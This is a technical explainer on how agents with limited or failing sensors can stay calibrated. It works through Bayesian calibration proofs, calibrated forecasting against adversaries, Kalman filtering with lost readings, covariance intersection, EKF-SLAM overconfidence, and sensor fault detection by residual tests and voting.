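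Losing information makes an agent less knowledgeable, but it need not make the agent wrong about how much it knows. Suppose an agent receives a reading x, which may be a photograph, a word or nothing at all, and reports q(x), the true probability that its claim holds given that reading. Now collect every occasion on which it reports 70%. These may include many different readings, but after each of them the claim is true 70% of the time, because that is what q(x) = 0.7 means. A mixture of groups that are each 70% true is itself 70% true. In symbols,

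P(true and q = 0.7) = sum over readings with q(x) = 0.7 of P(x) × 0.7 = 0.7 × P(q = 0.7).

Dividing by P(q = 0.7) gives P(true given q = 0.7) = 0.7, and the same steps work for any other value of q. The proof does not depend on how informative the readings are. If the agent has no input, every case looks the same, so it always reports the base rate, which is how often its claims come true. The result also holds for a faulty sensor, provided the probabilities allow for the fault.

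A narrow channel reduces an agent's resolution but need not harm its calibration. For example, three tomato robots all have a calibration error of zero but different Brier scores. The one with a colour camera is always certain and right, so it scores 0. The greyscale robot gives 70% to large tomatoes and 30% to small ones and scores 0.21. The one with no camera gives 50% to every tomato and scores 0.25.

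The greyscale robot is calibrated only on average across tomatoes that look the same to its camera. It gives large green tomatoes a 70% chance of being ripe, though none of them are. Someone with a colour camera could pick out those tomatoes and show that the robot is badly overconfident about them, but the robot can't tell them apart from the ripe ones.

The proof also depends on using the same probabilities to compute the agent's confidence and to calculate how often its claims come true. An agent that checks itself by reasoning alone uses its own beliefs for both, so it always concludes that it is calibrated. This is the idea behind Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster must be sure of his own long-run calibration. An outside examiner uses the actual frequencies, which may differ from the agent's beliefs.

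### Calibration on any sequence of events

An agent that doesn't know the true probabilities can't guarantee that it will be calibrated whatever happens if it uses a deterministic procedure, meaning one that computes each forecast from the past by a fixed rule. David Oakes and Dawid both showed this in 1985. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives a short argument in which an opponent controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. A forecast of 30%, for example, is always followed by rain, and every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

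An agent that computes its forecasts by Bayes' rule does so deterministically, so for each such agent there is a sequence of events on which it would be badly miscalibrated forever. By Dawid's theorem, the agent assigns that sequence a probability of zero.

Randomising avoids this problem. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and proves that a randomising forecaster can bring his forecasts as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of outcomes. He might, for example, toss a coin each morning to choose between announcing 30% and 60%. The opponent may know the procedure but must choose the weather before learning how the coin fell.

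Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, uses the minimax theorem of game theory to sketch a proof that a forecaster can guarantee near-calibration without knowing his opponent's strategy. The forecaster chooses from a finite list of forecasts, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, for a fixed number of days, so the game is finite. If he knew the opponent's strategy, he could announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the list, and over enough days he would be almost calibrated, so he has a good reply to every strategy. By the minimax theorem, a player who has a good reply to every strategy in such a game also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

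That proof doesn't tell the forecaster what to announce, but Hart also describes a simple procedure. For each forecast p on the list, the forecaster keeps a running gap:

gap(p) = rainy days after forecast p − p × all days with forecast p.

If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap (too much rain) and the higher with a negative one (too little). Such a pair always exists because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive. Suppose the gap is +2 at 40% and −1 at 50%. He announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the average gap, 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1, is zero. Rain would then widen the gap if he had announced 40% and narrow it if he had announced 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Whether or not it rains, the two effects nearly cancel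 on average, and the remainder shrinks as the forecasts on the list get closer together.

The forecaster needs to learn each day whether it rained, just as the counting rule for the obstacle detector needs feedback about obstacles. He doesn't need instruments or a theory of the weather, and Hart jokingly calls the method "back-casting".

The proof that no deterministic procedure can guarantee calibration also depends on scoring each distinct forecast separately. Against the opponent who reverses every forecast, a forecaster can announce a 50.01% chance of rain on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every other day. If the examiner scores the two figures separately, each is off by about 50 percentage points, but if he groups them, as the bins of a reliability diagram usually would, the forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure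 can guarantee calibration against every opponent when nearby forecasts count together in this smoothed way.

### Whether calibration is worth having

If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything, calibration is poor evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart measure expertise by refinement, the average variance of outcomes among occasions with the same forecast. It equals the Brier score minus the calibration error. In one of their examples, rain usually lasts exactly two days. The chance of rain is 90% after the first rainy day and 10% after the second. A forecaster who gives each situation its own forecast has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on those days. One who groups days so that half are rainy has a variance of 0.25. Sorting cases more finely never makes refinement worse, so another sensor never makes an agent worse off if it knows how to interpret the readings.

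The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld went further in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) and doubted that calibration can serve as a standard. He argued that in the long run it gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is sure of being calibrated. In the short run, it rewards forecasters for hiding what they know. Suppose a forecaster has given a 50% chance of rain on nine days, and it rained on four of them. On the tenth day, a satellite picture makes him 90% sure of rain. If he reports 90%, he expects an ECE of 0.068 over the ten days. If he ignores the picture and repeats 50%, he expects a better ECE of 0.01, because rain would make it five rainy days out of ten. The Brier score, where lower is also better, favors the honest report. For the tenth day, he expects a score of 0.09 if he reports 90% and 0.25 if he repeats 50%.

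Seidenfeld also objected to calibration tests that ignore connections between questions. A robot might make ten claims at 90% confidence based on a single camera image. The claims are all true or all false depending on whether the image is sound, so the test shows either 100% or 0% accuracy even when 90% was the right confidence level. This matters for any agent with few input channels, because many of its claims will share a source.

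These objections tell against calibration as the only standard, or as one that a short record can test. They don't make miscalibration harmless.

### When the prior is wrong or the world changes

The calibration proof assumed that the agent has the true probabilities, and an agent that senses little relies on that assumption most. Suppose a cold spring leaves only 20% of tomatoes ripe, but all three robots still assume that half are. As before, 70% of ripe tomatoes and 30% of unripe ones are large.

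| Robot | Confidence that a tomato is ripe | ECE when half are ripe | ECE when 20% are ripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Greyscale camera, judges by size | 30% or 70% | 0 | 0.25 |
| No camera | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |

The colour camera's evidence is strong enough to override the outdated prior. The robot without a camera has only the prior, so its confidence is off by the prior's full error. The greyscale robot does only slightly better. It gives large tomatoes a 70% chance of being ripe when 37% are, and small ones a 30% chance when 10% are. The errors would be the same if the prior had been wrong from the start. The greyscale robot would also go wrong if the farm switched to a variety whose small tomatoes ripen first, even with half the crop ripe, because its knowledge of how size relates to ripeness would be out of date.

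### When missing input is itself evidence

An agent that notices a missing input should keep its prior only if the channel fails equally often in every state of the world, and often it doesn't. Suppose there is fog 20% of the time, and a camera drops half its frames in fog but only 5% in clear air. Out of 1,000 frames, 200 fall in fog, and the camera drops 100 of them. It also drops 40 of the 800 clear ones. Fog is present for 100 of the 140 dropped frames, so a dropped frame should raise the agent's probability of fog from 20% to 71%. The odds of fog rise tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4, because the camera is ten times as likely to drop a frame in fog.

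An agent that treats a dropped frame as no evidence keeps its estimate of the chance of fog at 20%, which is 51 percentage points too low. If every frame that does arrive shows the weather clearly, the agent is right about all of those, and its overall ECE is only 0.07 because 14% of frames are dropped. The calibration proof still holds here, provided the agent counts "no frame" as a possible reading and knows how often each kind of weather produces it.

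When several frames in a row are missing, the agent should also consider that the camera's cable may have come loose, which would lose every frame in any weather. Without that hypothesis, two missing frames in a row raise the probability of fog to 96%, assuming that the weather stays the same over those frames and the camera drops each one independently. With a 1% prior for a loose cable, the probability of fog is 68% after one missing frame and 84% after two, but it falls to 51% after five and 22% after ten, close to where it began. It falls because a long gap is more likely to come from a loose cable than from fog, and a loose cable is no evidence about the weather.

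The agent can calculate all these figures only if it knows how often the camera fails in fog, and it can't learn this from the camera because dropped frames don't show the weather. If the agent estimates how common fog is from the 860 frames it receives, 100 of which are foggy, it concludes that the rate is about 12%. It would get the same counts if the rate really were 12% and the camera dropped 14% of frames whatever the weather.

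| World | Foggy frames received | Clear frames received | Frames dropped | Share of dropped frames with fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 20% of the time, camera fails more often in fog | 100 | 760 | 140 | 71% |
| Fog 12% of the time, camera fails equally often in all weather | 100 | 760 | 140 | 12% |

The agent cannot tell these worlds apart, just as the greyscale robot cannot tell red tomatoes from green ones, yet the agent should have very different confidence in each when a frame goes missing. The order of the frames may help. Fog lasts for a while, so gaps that cluster among foggy frames suggest that fog causes them. Otherwise the agent needs a second sensor that keeps working in fog, such as a humidity sensor.

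## How should confidence change as sensors are combined, interrupted or lost?

An agent with several sensors has to combine their readings into one estimate with a stated uncertainty, a process engineers call sensor fusion. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is fog, it can multiply the odds of fog by each sensor's likelihood ratio, provided the sensors err independently. For a quantity, such as a distance, it needs to know how much weight to give each reading and how uncertain the combined estimate is.

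### Weighting sensors by their precision

Suppose a robot measures its distance to a wall with a sonar and a laser. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The sonar's errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm and the laser's 1 cm, so their variances (the average squared errors) are 4 cm² and 1 cm².

If the robot gives the sonar a weight of w and the laser 1 − w, the combined estimate has a variance of

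w² × 4 + (1 − w)² × 1.

This is smallest when its derivative, 8w − 2(1 − w), is zero, which happens at w = 0.2. The laser therefore gets a weight of 0.8, and the variance is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. In general, each sensor's weight is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its variance, and the precisions add up:

1 / fused variance = 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem by multiplying the likelihoods of the two readings. A prior adds one more precision to the sum. The fused variance is always lower than that of the better sensor, however poor the other one is.

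If the robot loses the laser, the variance returns to 4. If the laser still works but less well, the robot should assume a higher variance for it, which reduces the laser's weight. A missing input is the limiting case, with infinite variance and zero weight.

| Laser | Weight of the laser | Fused variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working (variance 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | ±1.8 cm |
| Degraded (variance 16) | 0.2 | 3.2 | ±3.5 cm |
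| Missing | 0 | 4 | ±3.9 cm |

Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in a storm that raises the assumed variance of its rain-spattered camera and relies more on its radar until the rain clears. The stated uncertainty must change along with the weights. If a program switches to the sonar alone but keeps reporting a variance of 0.8, its 95% intervals will contain the true distance only 62% of the time.

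The fused variance depends on the sensors' assumed variances but not on their readings. If the sonar reads 410 cm and the laser 412 cm, the estimate is 411.6 cm. If the laser reads 430 cm instead, the estimate is 426 cm, and the stated variance is still 0.8, even though 426 cm is eight standard deviations from the sonar's reading and four from the laser's. Such a disagreement would almost never happen under the assumptions above, so the rule does not account for it.

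### Prediction between readings

A moving robot also has to allow for its readings going out of date. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the next state and correcting the prediction with a reading. In the simplest version, the filter tracks one number. At each step that number is multiplied by a growth factor a and receives a random disturbance of variance q, and each reading has variance r. If p is the variance of the current estimate, the filter works as follows:

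- **Prediction:** multiply the estimate by a, add any known motion, and replace p with a²p + q.
- **Correction:** compute the gain K = p / (p + r), move the estimate by K × (reading − estimate), and replace p with (1 − K)p.

The correction is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction taking the place of a second sensor.

Suppose a robot drives along a track at 1 metre per second and gets its position from a radio beacon once a second. Here a = 1. Wheel slip adds a variance of 1 square metre every second, and the beacon's readings have a variance of 2. The robot starts with an estimate of 10 metres and a variance of 1. A second later it predicts 11 metres with a variance of 2. The prediction is as uncertain as the beacon's reading, so the gain is 0.5. If the beacon reads 13 metres, the new estimate is 12 metres and the variance is back to 1. From then on the variance alternates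 between 2 after each prediction and 1 after each reading. A robot that starts less certain soon approaches the same cycle. If its variance starts at 5, the next three readings bring it down to 1.5, 1.11 and 1.03.

When the beacon stops transmitting, the robot can only predict, and the variance rises by 1 every second. After ten missed readings the variance is 11, a standard deviation of 3.3 metres. If a reading arrives a second later, the gain is 0.86 instead of the usual 0.5, because the prediction is now much less reliable. That reading lowers the variance from 12 to 1.7.

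A late reading needs different treatment from a missing one. If a satellite position arrives 300 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has moved 9 metres since the sensor took the reading. A filter that treats the position as current introduces an error that its stated variance does not include. Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a short history of estimates, so that the filter can insert the reading at the time the sensor took it and recompute the later estimates.

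### How many readings an agent can afford to lose

The robot's variance grows slowly during a silence because old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them. In an unstable system, the old errors also grow. When a machine is balancing a pole, for example, a small error in its estimate of the tilt gets larger as the pole falls. With a growth factor of 1.25, each old error grows by a quarter at every step, so the variance from old errors grows by a factor of 1.25², or 1.5625.

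Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many readings such a filter can lose. They assumed that each reading arrives with the same probability, independently of the others, and treated a missing one as a reading with infinite variance. For a single unstable quantity, they proved that the expected error variance stays bounded only if the arrival probability is above

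1 − 1/a².

For a growth factor of 1.25, the threshold is 36%. In simulations, the estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of readings arrived but not when 40% did. For systems with several linked quantities, the analysis gave only upper and lower bounds on the threshold in the general case.

The threshold exists because longer gaps are less likely but increase the variance more. If each reading arrives with probability λ, the chance of missing k in a row is (1 − λ)^k, while a gap of that length multiplies the variance by about a^(2k). Gaps of length k therefore contribute about ((1 − λ)a²)^k to the average variance. The sum over all lengths is finite only if (1 − λ)a² is below 1, which rearranges to the formula above. With a growth factor a of 1.25, (1 − λ)a² is 1.09 when 30% of readings arrive and 0.94 when 40% do.

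The variance can be small most of the time even when its average is infinite. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in a later paper also titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the variance settles into a stable long-run distribution at any arrival rate above zero. In one of their examples, a² is 2, so the threshold for a finite average is 50%. The variance of the next prediction is always below 3 if a reading has just arrived, however large it was before, and it roughly doubles with each missing reading. If 40% of readings arrive, the variance is below 7 at least 64% of the time. But 0.6% of the time the filter has missed ten or more readings in a row, and then the variance is about 3,500 or higher. These rare, long gaps make the average infinite. An operator should therefore check how often the variance exceeds what the task can tolerate, as well as whether its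 average is finite.

Real gaps may also be longer than the theorem assumes. In an earlier version of their paper, Sinopoli and colleagues noted that losses in a sensor network are generally correlated. Suppose a network delivers 90% of readings, but after losing one it loses the next with a probability of 0.7. Each further step of a gap then multiplies the gap's probability by 0.7 and the variance by about 1.5625. The product of these factors is 1.09, which is greater than 1, so the average variance is infinite even though 90% is far above the 36% threshold.

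The filter remains calibrated despite this because it records which readings arrived, so its stated variance rises during a gap as fast as its actual errors do. A controller that reads the variance can slow down or stop in time.

Suppose instead that the filter has no such record, and when the beacon goes silent, the software keeps sending the robot the last reading as if it were new. After ten seconds the robot has driven about 10 metres, but its estimate has advanced by only 1 metre because every correction pulls it halfway back to the old position. The stated variance is still 1, so the estimate is wrong by about nine stated standard deviations.

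### Comparing stated variances with real errors

Engineers call a filter consistent if its errors average zero and are as large as its stated variance implies. They can check this wherever they know the true state, for example in a simulation. The usual measure is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

NEES = average of (error² / stated variance).

A consistent filter has a NEES close to 1. A value of 4 means the filter is overconfident, with errors typically twice its stated standard deviation, and a value below 1 means it is underconfident. If a filter estimates several quantities, its covariance matrix, which also records how their errors are correlated, replaces the variance. The ideal value is then the number of quantities, unless the engineer divides by that number to bring it back to 1.

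The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) varies by chance, so a single error is weak evidence of whether a filter is consistent. For a consistent filter that tracks one quantity, the average NEES over 50 independent runs falls between 0.65 and 1.43 about 95% of the time.

### Shared errors counted as independent

Suppose the laser's readings, each with a variance of 1, reach the robot by two network routes, and the fusion program treats the two copies as separate readings. It adds their precisions and reports a variance of 0.5. But averaging two identical numbers gives the same number, so the real variance is still 1. The NEES is 1/0.5 = 2, and the robot's 95% intervals contain the true distance only 83% of the time. A test with 50 runs would detect the problem more than nine times in ten. More copies would keep lowering the reported variance without adding information, and with ten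 copies it would be 0.1 and the NEES 10.

Readings that share some of their error are more common than exact copies. Gammelli and colleagues mention, as examples, sensors mounted on the same body, estimates that rely on the same map, and data streams that already include one another's measurements. If two readings of variance 1 have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75, rather than the 0.5 it would have if they were uncorrelated.

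One sensor's readings can also share an error over time. Suppose someone mounted the laser slightly out of place, which adds a constant error with a variance of 1. After 100 readings of a fixed distance, the random errors have averaged out to a variance of 0.01. The filter reports that figure, but the actual variance is 1.01. Gammelli and colleagues suggest having the filter estimate the constant error as well. This works only if something else, such as a wall at a known distance, lets the filter separate the constant error from the distance.

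Two robots that exchange estimates can avoid double counting by sending only the information each has added. Say both start from the same map, which gives a landmark's position with a variance of 1, and each then takes an independent reading of variance 1. Each robot's precision, the inverse of its variance, is now 2. Adding the two precisions gives 4, which counts the map twice. The correct total is 3, one for the map and one for each reading, so the variance should be 0.33 instead of 0.25. But the robots have to keep track of what information they share, which is hard in a large network where estimates pass through many robots.

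Covariance intersection is a way to fuse two estimates without knowing how their errors are related. For estimates z₁ and z₂ with variances V₁ and V₂, it gives

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

estimate = V × (ω z₁/V₁ + (1 − ω) z₂/V₂),

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses to make V small. Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions in full, whereas covariance intersection takes their weighted average. For two copies of a reading with variance 1, it gives a variance of 1 whatever the value of ω, which is correct.

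The stated variance V is never too small, provided that V₁ and V₂ are not too small themselves. If the two estimates have errors e₁ and e₂, the fused estimate has the error V × (ω e₁/V₁ + (1 − ω) e₂/V₂). The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so the average squared error is at most V² × (ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂), which is V² × 1/V, or V. This bound holds for any correlation between e₁ and e₂. However, covariance intersection cannot repair an estimate that was already overconfident.

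This safety makes the estimate less precise. For the independent sonar and laser, covariance intersection does best by ignoring the sonar, which gives a variance of 1 instead of 0.8. When estimating a single quantity, it can never improve on the better sensor.

Covariance intersection is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures a car's distance with a variance of 1 and its sideways position with a variance of 4, and a camera does the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 for both, so the total falls from 5 for either sensor alone to 3.2. Ordinary fusion would give 0.8 for both. If the errors are independent, the two methods produce the same estimate here, and the only drawback of covariance intersection is underconfidence, with a NEES of 0.5.

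*State Estimation* (2026) explains this pessimism by noting that covariance intersection treats all its sources as totally correlated, so it cannot exploit any independence between them. An engineer who knows nothing about the correlation may have no better option, since *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) concludes that covariance intersection is optimal for fusion that must never understate the error. Some knowledge of the correlation makes a better estimate possible. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines a variant that treats each error as the sum of an independent part and a part that may be shared. If two readings of variance 1 each have a possibly shared part of 0.5, this variant gives 0.75, compared with 0.5 for ordinary fusion and 1 for plain covariance intersection. The real variance is 0.75 if the shared part is identical in both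 readings.

### When a filter appears to measure the unobservable

A filter can also become overconfident even when its sensors are sound and independent. The best-studied case is a robot that builds a map while locating itself on it (simultaneous localisation and mapping). If the robot has no compass and measures only where landmarks are relative to itself, rotating the robot and all the landmarks together would not change any reading. The robot's heading relative to north is therefore unobservable, and its uncertainty about that heading should never fall below its starting value.

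It does fall in the standard filter for this task, the extended Kalman filter, because of a step called linearisation. The basic Kalman filter requires every reading to vary linearly with the state, but angles and distances do not. The extended filter therefore replaces each curved relationship with a straight line that fits it at the current estimate.

Suppose a robot stands still, facing roughly north, with a landmark about 10 metres ahead. Let θ be the small unknown angle in radians between the robot's heading and north, and y the landmark's unknown distance to one side of the line running north from the robot. Relative to the robot's heading, the landmark is about y − 10θ metres to the side. A reading of this offset gives no information about θ alone, because a larger θ with a correspondingly larger y would fit just as well.

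Suppose noise in other readings shifts the estimated distance to the landmark from 10 to 10.1 metres. The filter linearises again and treats the next reading as a measurement of y − 10.1θ. Two equations with different coefficients are enough to solve for two unknowns, so the filter treats θ as measured. After 100 readings at each estimated distance, with 10 cm of noise in each, the filter would report a standard deviation of at most about 8 degrees for the heading, however uncertain the heading was before. This apparent precision comes entirely from the change in estimated distance. The filter would have avoided the error by using the same distance throughout, even a slightly wrong one.

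In *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, Barrau and Bonnabel (2016) give the general condition for avoiding it, which is that the filter's corrections must cancel exactly. This has probability zero because the corrections depend on random noise.

Researchers took some years to find the cause. According to the history in *Affine EKF* (Song, Zhao and Huang, 2024), Julier and Uhlmann first showed that the filter understates its uncertainty, even for a stationary vehicle. Bailey and colleagues found that more careful approximations did not prevent this, but linearising at the true positions did. This is possible only in simulation, because a real robot has to estimate those positions. Huang and colleagues then traced the problem to the heading, which the filter wrongly treats as observable.

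Barrau and Bonnabel simulated a robot that drove ten times around a loop 15 metres across, past 20 landmarks. In one plotted run, the standard filter's uncertainty estimate for the robot's heading shrank over time while the actual error moved outside the 99% range. Over 50 runs, their own filter's NEES stayed close to 1, while the standard filter was strongly overconfident.

Their repair changes what the filter counts as an error. In the small example, it amounts to tracking the landmark's offset from the robot's line of sight instead of its distance from the north line. A reading measures that offset directly, and θ no longer appears in the equation, so a change in the estimated distance cannot create information about θ. Hao, Tian and He (2025), in *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework*, place this "invariant" filter among four kinds of repair:

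- Some filters constrain the linearisation, for instance by always using the first estimate of each position. This is simple, but a poor first estimate then causes errors that last.
- Robot-centred filters describe the map relative to the robot, but there is no general recipe for choosing the description.
- Invariant filters rely on a mathematical symmetry of the problem, which may be hard to find for a new one.
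- Transformation-based filters change variables so that the unobservable direction no longer depends on the estimate. Hao and colleagues give a general procedure for this, as do Song and colleagues with a related method.

Hao and colleagues compared several filters on robots that locate themselves by observing one another, first in 100 simulated trials and then on nine recordings of five real robots. The table's last column omits the ninth recording, in which barriers blocked the robots' views and many readings were assigned to the wrong robot.

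| Filter | Heading NEES, simulated (ideal 1) | Position error, simulated | Position error, real, all nine | Position error, real, first eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard extended | 8.23 | 5.10 m | 1.78 m | 1.28 m |
| Unscented (uses test points instead of a straight line) | 3.52 | 4.33 m | 2.23 m | 1.25 m |
| First-estimate | 1.38 | 3.93 m | 1.99 m | 1.01 m |
| Invariant | 1.30 | 3.73 m | 1.86 m | 0.98 m |
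| Transformation-based (second version) | 1.19 | 3.65 m | 1.33 m | 0.89 m |

In the simulation, the filters whose reported uncertainty better matched their actual errors were also more accurate. A filter that underestimates the uncertainty in its heading gives new readings too little weight, which makes its later estimates worse. The real recordings mostly showed the same pattern, but treating the heading correctly does not protect a filter from false readings. Over all nine recordings, the first-estimate and invariant filters had larger position errors than the standard one, entirely because of the ninth, where their errors were 9.8 and 8.9 metres against 5.7 for the standard filter.

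The problem nearly disappears when the robots have an outside reference. When Hao and colleagues gave the filters landmarks at known positions, the heading was observable most of the time, so the standard filter's average position error was 0.259 metres, close to the best filter's 0.252 metres.

### Noise that the model understates

Every stated variance so far has depended on the noise figures an engineer gave the filter. Suppose the track robot's beacon readings have a variance of 8 instead of the assumed 2. The filter keeps using a gain of 0.5 and stating a variance of 1, but its real error variance after each reading is 3, so its NEES is 3. With the correct figure, it would use a lower gain and its real error variance would be 2.37. The wrong figure makes the robot both overconfident and less accurate. Multiplying the stated variance by three would fix the calibration but leave the real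 variance at 3, because the gain would still be too high.

*Uncertainty Calibration for Robotic Navigation and Vision*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, found overconfidence of this kind in an extended Kalman filter that navigates with a camera and motion sensors. The overconfidence was systematic, so the filter's uncertainty estimates could be corrected. However, the thesis also found that errors in tracking features from one camera image to the next did not average zero or follow a normal distribution, and that they varied with the type of motion, the speed and the tracking algorithm. A single noise figure for the camera will therefore be too low in some conditions and too high in others.

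A robot can state the correct variance and still be overconfident about extreme errors, if these are more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose the laser's errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm on 95% of readings, but 10 cm on the other 5%, when the beam hits glass. The overall variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95 cm². A robot that uses only the laser and states this variance has a NEES of exactly 1, and its 95% intervals contain the true value 97% of the time. But its 99.9% intervals contain the true value only 98% of the time, so errors that should occur once in a thousand readings occur about once in fifty. The NEES does not show this because it pools the ordinary readings with the bad ones.

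If the robot allows for such errors, it has to consider which of its sensors is wrong when they disagree. Suppose the sonar reads 410 cm and the laser 430 cm, and each sensor has a 5% chance of an error ten times its usual size. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 66% that only the sonar is badly off, which puts the wall near 430 cm, and 31% that only the laser is, which puts it near 411 cm. In the remaining 3% of cases, both are badly off. The wall is almost certainly not within a centimetre of 426 cm, the answer that inverse-variance weighting gave with a standard deviation of 0.9 cm. A Kalman filter cannot represent two separate possibilities because it keeps only one estimate and one variance.

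## Can an agent tell from its own readings that a sensor has failed?

If a sonar measures the distance to a wall as 410 cm and a laser measures it as 430 cm, ordinary errors of 1 or 2 cm can't explain the gap, so at least one sensor has probably failed. An agent with only one sensor can look for similar evidence by comparing each reading with a prediction.

### Comparing readings with predictions

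The residual is the difference between a reading and its prediction. A residual test divides it by its expected spread and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The robot on the track, for example, predicts its position with a variance of 2 square metres and then gets a beacon reading that also has a variance of 2. If the beacon is working properly, the residual has a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 metres. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the alarm goes off whenever the reading is more than 6 metres from the prediction.

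A low threshold causes many false alarms, and a high one misses many faults. The table shows this for a fault that suddenly shifts the beacon's readings by 4 or 8 metres.

| Threshold | False alarms from a sound beacon | Chance of catching a 4 m fault on its first reading | Chance of catching an 8 m fault on its first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (4 m) | 1 reading in 22 | 50% | 98% |
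| 3 standard deviations (6 m) | 1 in 370 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 standard deviations (8 m) | 1 in 16,000 | 2% | 50% |

When faults are rare, most alarms are false, just as most positive results for heroin came from people who don't use it. If the beacon develops an 8-metre fault once in 100,000 readings, the middle threshold produces about 270 false alarms over those readings, and only about one alarm in 320 is the first sign of a real fault.

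A filter can ignore a suspicious reading without rejecting the sensor, then check whether later readings are also suspicious. In *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025), a test on single readings detected a brief spike but did poorly on intermittent dropouts, while a moving average of the test statistic detected a persistent anomaly.

### Why a slow drift can pass

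The prediction depends on earlier readings from the same sensor, so a fault can corrupt it too. If the beacon develops a constant 4-metre error and no alarm goes off, the filter moves its estimate halfway to each new reading. The residual averages 4 metres at first, then 2, then 1. After ten readings the average is almost zero, and the robot's estimate is 4 metres off with a stated standard deviation of 1 metre.

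A drift doesn't even cause the initial jump. If the beacon's error grows by half a metre every second, the residual settles at an average of 1 metre, which is half its standard deviation. With the middle threshold, the alarm then goes off on 0.6% of readings instead of 0.3%. After a minute the estimate is wrong by more than 29 metres, and there is about a two-thirds chance that no alarm has sounded.

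The robot would detect this drift if it ignored the beacon for that minute and predicted its position from wheel turns alone. The gap between that prediction and the beacon's reading should have a standard deviation of about 8 metres. The actual gap of 30 metres is nearly four times that.

*On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) compared such tests in 5,000 simulations, with thresholds that gave a false alarm on about 1% of readings. The table shows the share of faulty readings that each test flagged.

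| Test | Sudden constant error | Drift | Oscillating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter's residual, single reading | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Kalman filter's residual, summed over about 2,000 readings | 75% | 37% | 85% |
| Prediction that the readings never correct | 80% | 61% | 1% |

The single-reading test did hardly better than chance. Summing over many readings helped but was slow, and its first alarm for the drift came on average 2,878 readings after the fault began. The uncorrected prediction took 847 readings but missed the oscillating error, so no one test was best for every fault. The uncorrected prediction also benefited from the stability of the simulated system, in which old prediction errors died out, whereas the robot's errors from counting wheel turns accumulate.

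### From one sensor to three

If an altimeter has read 5 metres too high since it left the factory, its residuals will look normal. Its readings would be the same if the aircraft were 5 metres higher and the altimeter were accurate, so no amount of data from it can separate the bias from the height. A second altimeter can reveal a disagreement, but not which one is right. With a third, the agent can identify the faulty one, provided that only one has failed.

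Suppose three altimeters read 100, 101 and 140 metres, and each normally has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Their average, 113.7 metres, is far from all three readings. The first two differ by 1 metre, which is normal, but the third is about 40 metres from both. A majority vote therefore drops the third and averages the other two, which gives 100.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres.

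How far to trust the vote depends on how the altimeters fail. Suppose each one fails independently on one flight in 1,000, and a failed altimeter is equally likely to show any height within a 1,000-metre range. For the first two to be wrong, both would have to fail and then agree by chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds are about 220,000 to 1 that the third has failed rather than the first two.

But the first two altimeters may measure air pressure through the same tube, in which case a blockage would shift both readings by the same amount. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. The readings fit this explanation and a failure of the third altimeter equally well. If the two faults are equally likely, the odds are even, and the aircraft may well be at 140 metres. If a blockage is ten times less likely, the odds are still only 10 to 1 that the third altimeter has failed. More altimeters on the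 same tube would not improve these odds, but one that uses radar would.

### Sensors that send conflicting reports

Voting is harder in a network, where a faulty sensor may send different readings to different recipients. Richard Brooks and Sitharama Iyengar published an algorithm for this problem in 1996. Each sensor's computer sends the others an interval that should contain the true value. If up to f of the N sensors may be faulty, each computer keeps only the regions that at least N − f intervals cover. It then averages the midpoints of these regions, giving more weight to those that more intervals cover, and reports the average and the full range of the regions.

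For example, three working altimeters send the intervals 98–102, 99–103 and 100–104 metres. A faulty fourth sends 138–142 to one computer and 101–105 to another. The first computer keeps 100–102 and reports 101 metres. The second keeps 100–103 and reports 101.5 metres. Both ranges contain the true height, which must lie between 100 and 102 metres if the three working altimeters are correct.

The algorithm's guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, so tolerating one faulty sensor takes at least four. With three, the faulty sensor could send each of the other two an interval that supports that sensor's reading, and neither could identify the faulty one. The simple vote needs only three altimeters because everyone sees the same readings. Both limits apply to the number of faulty sensors, whatever the cause, so a single blocked tube that feeds two of the four altimeters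 breaks the guarantee.

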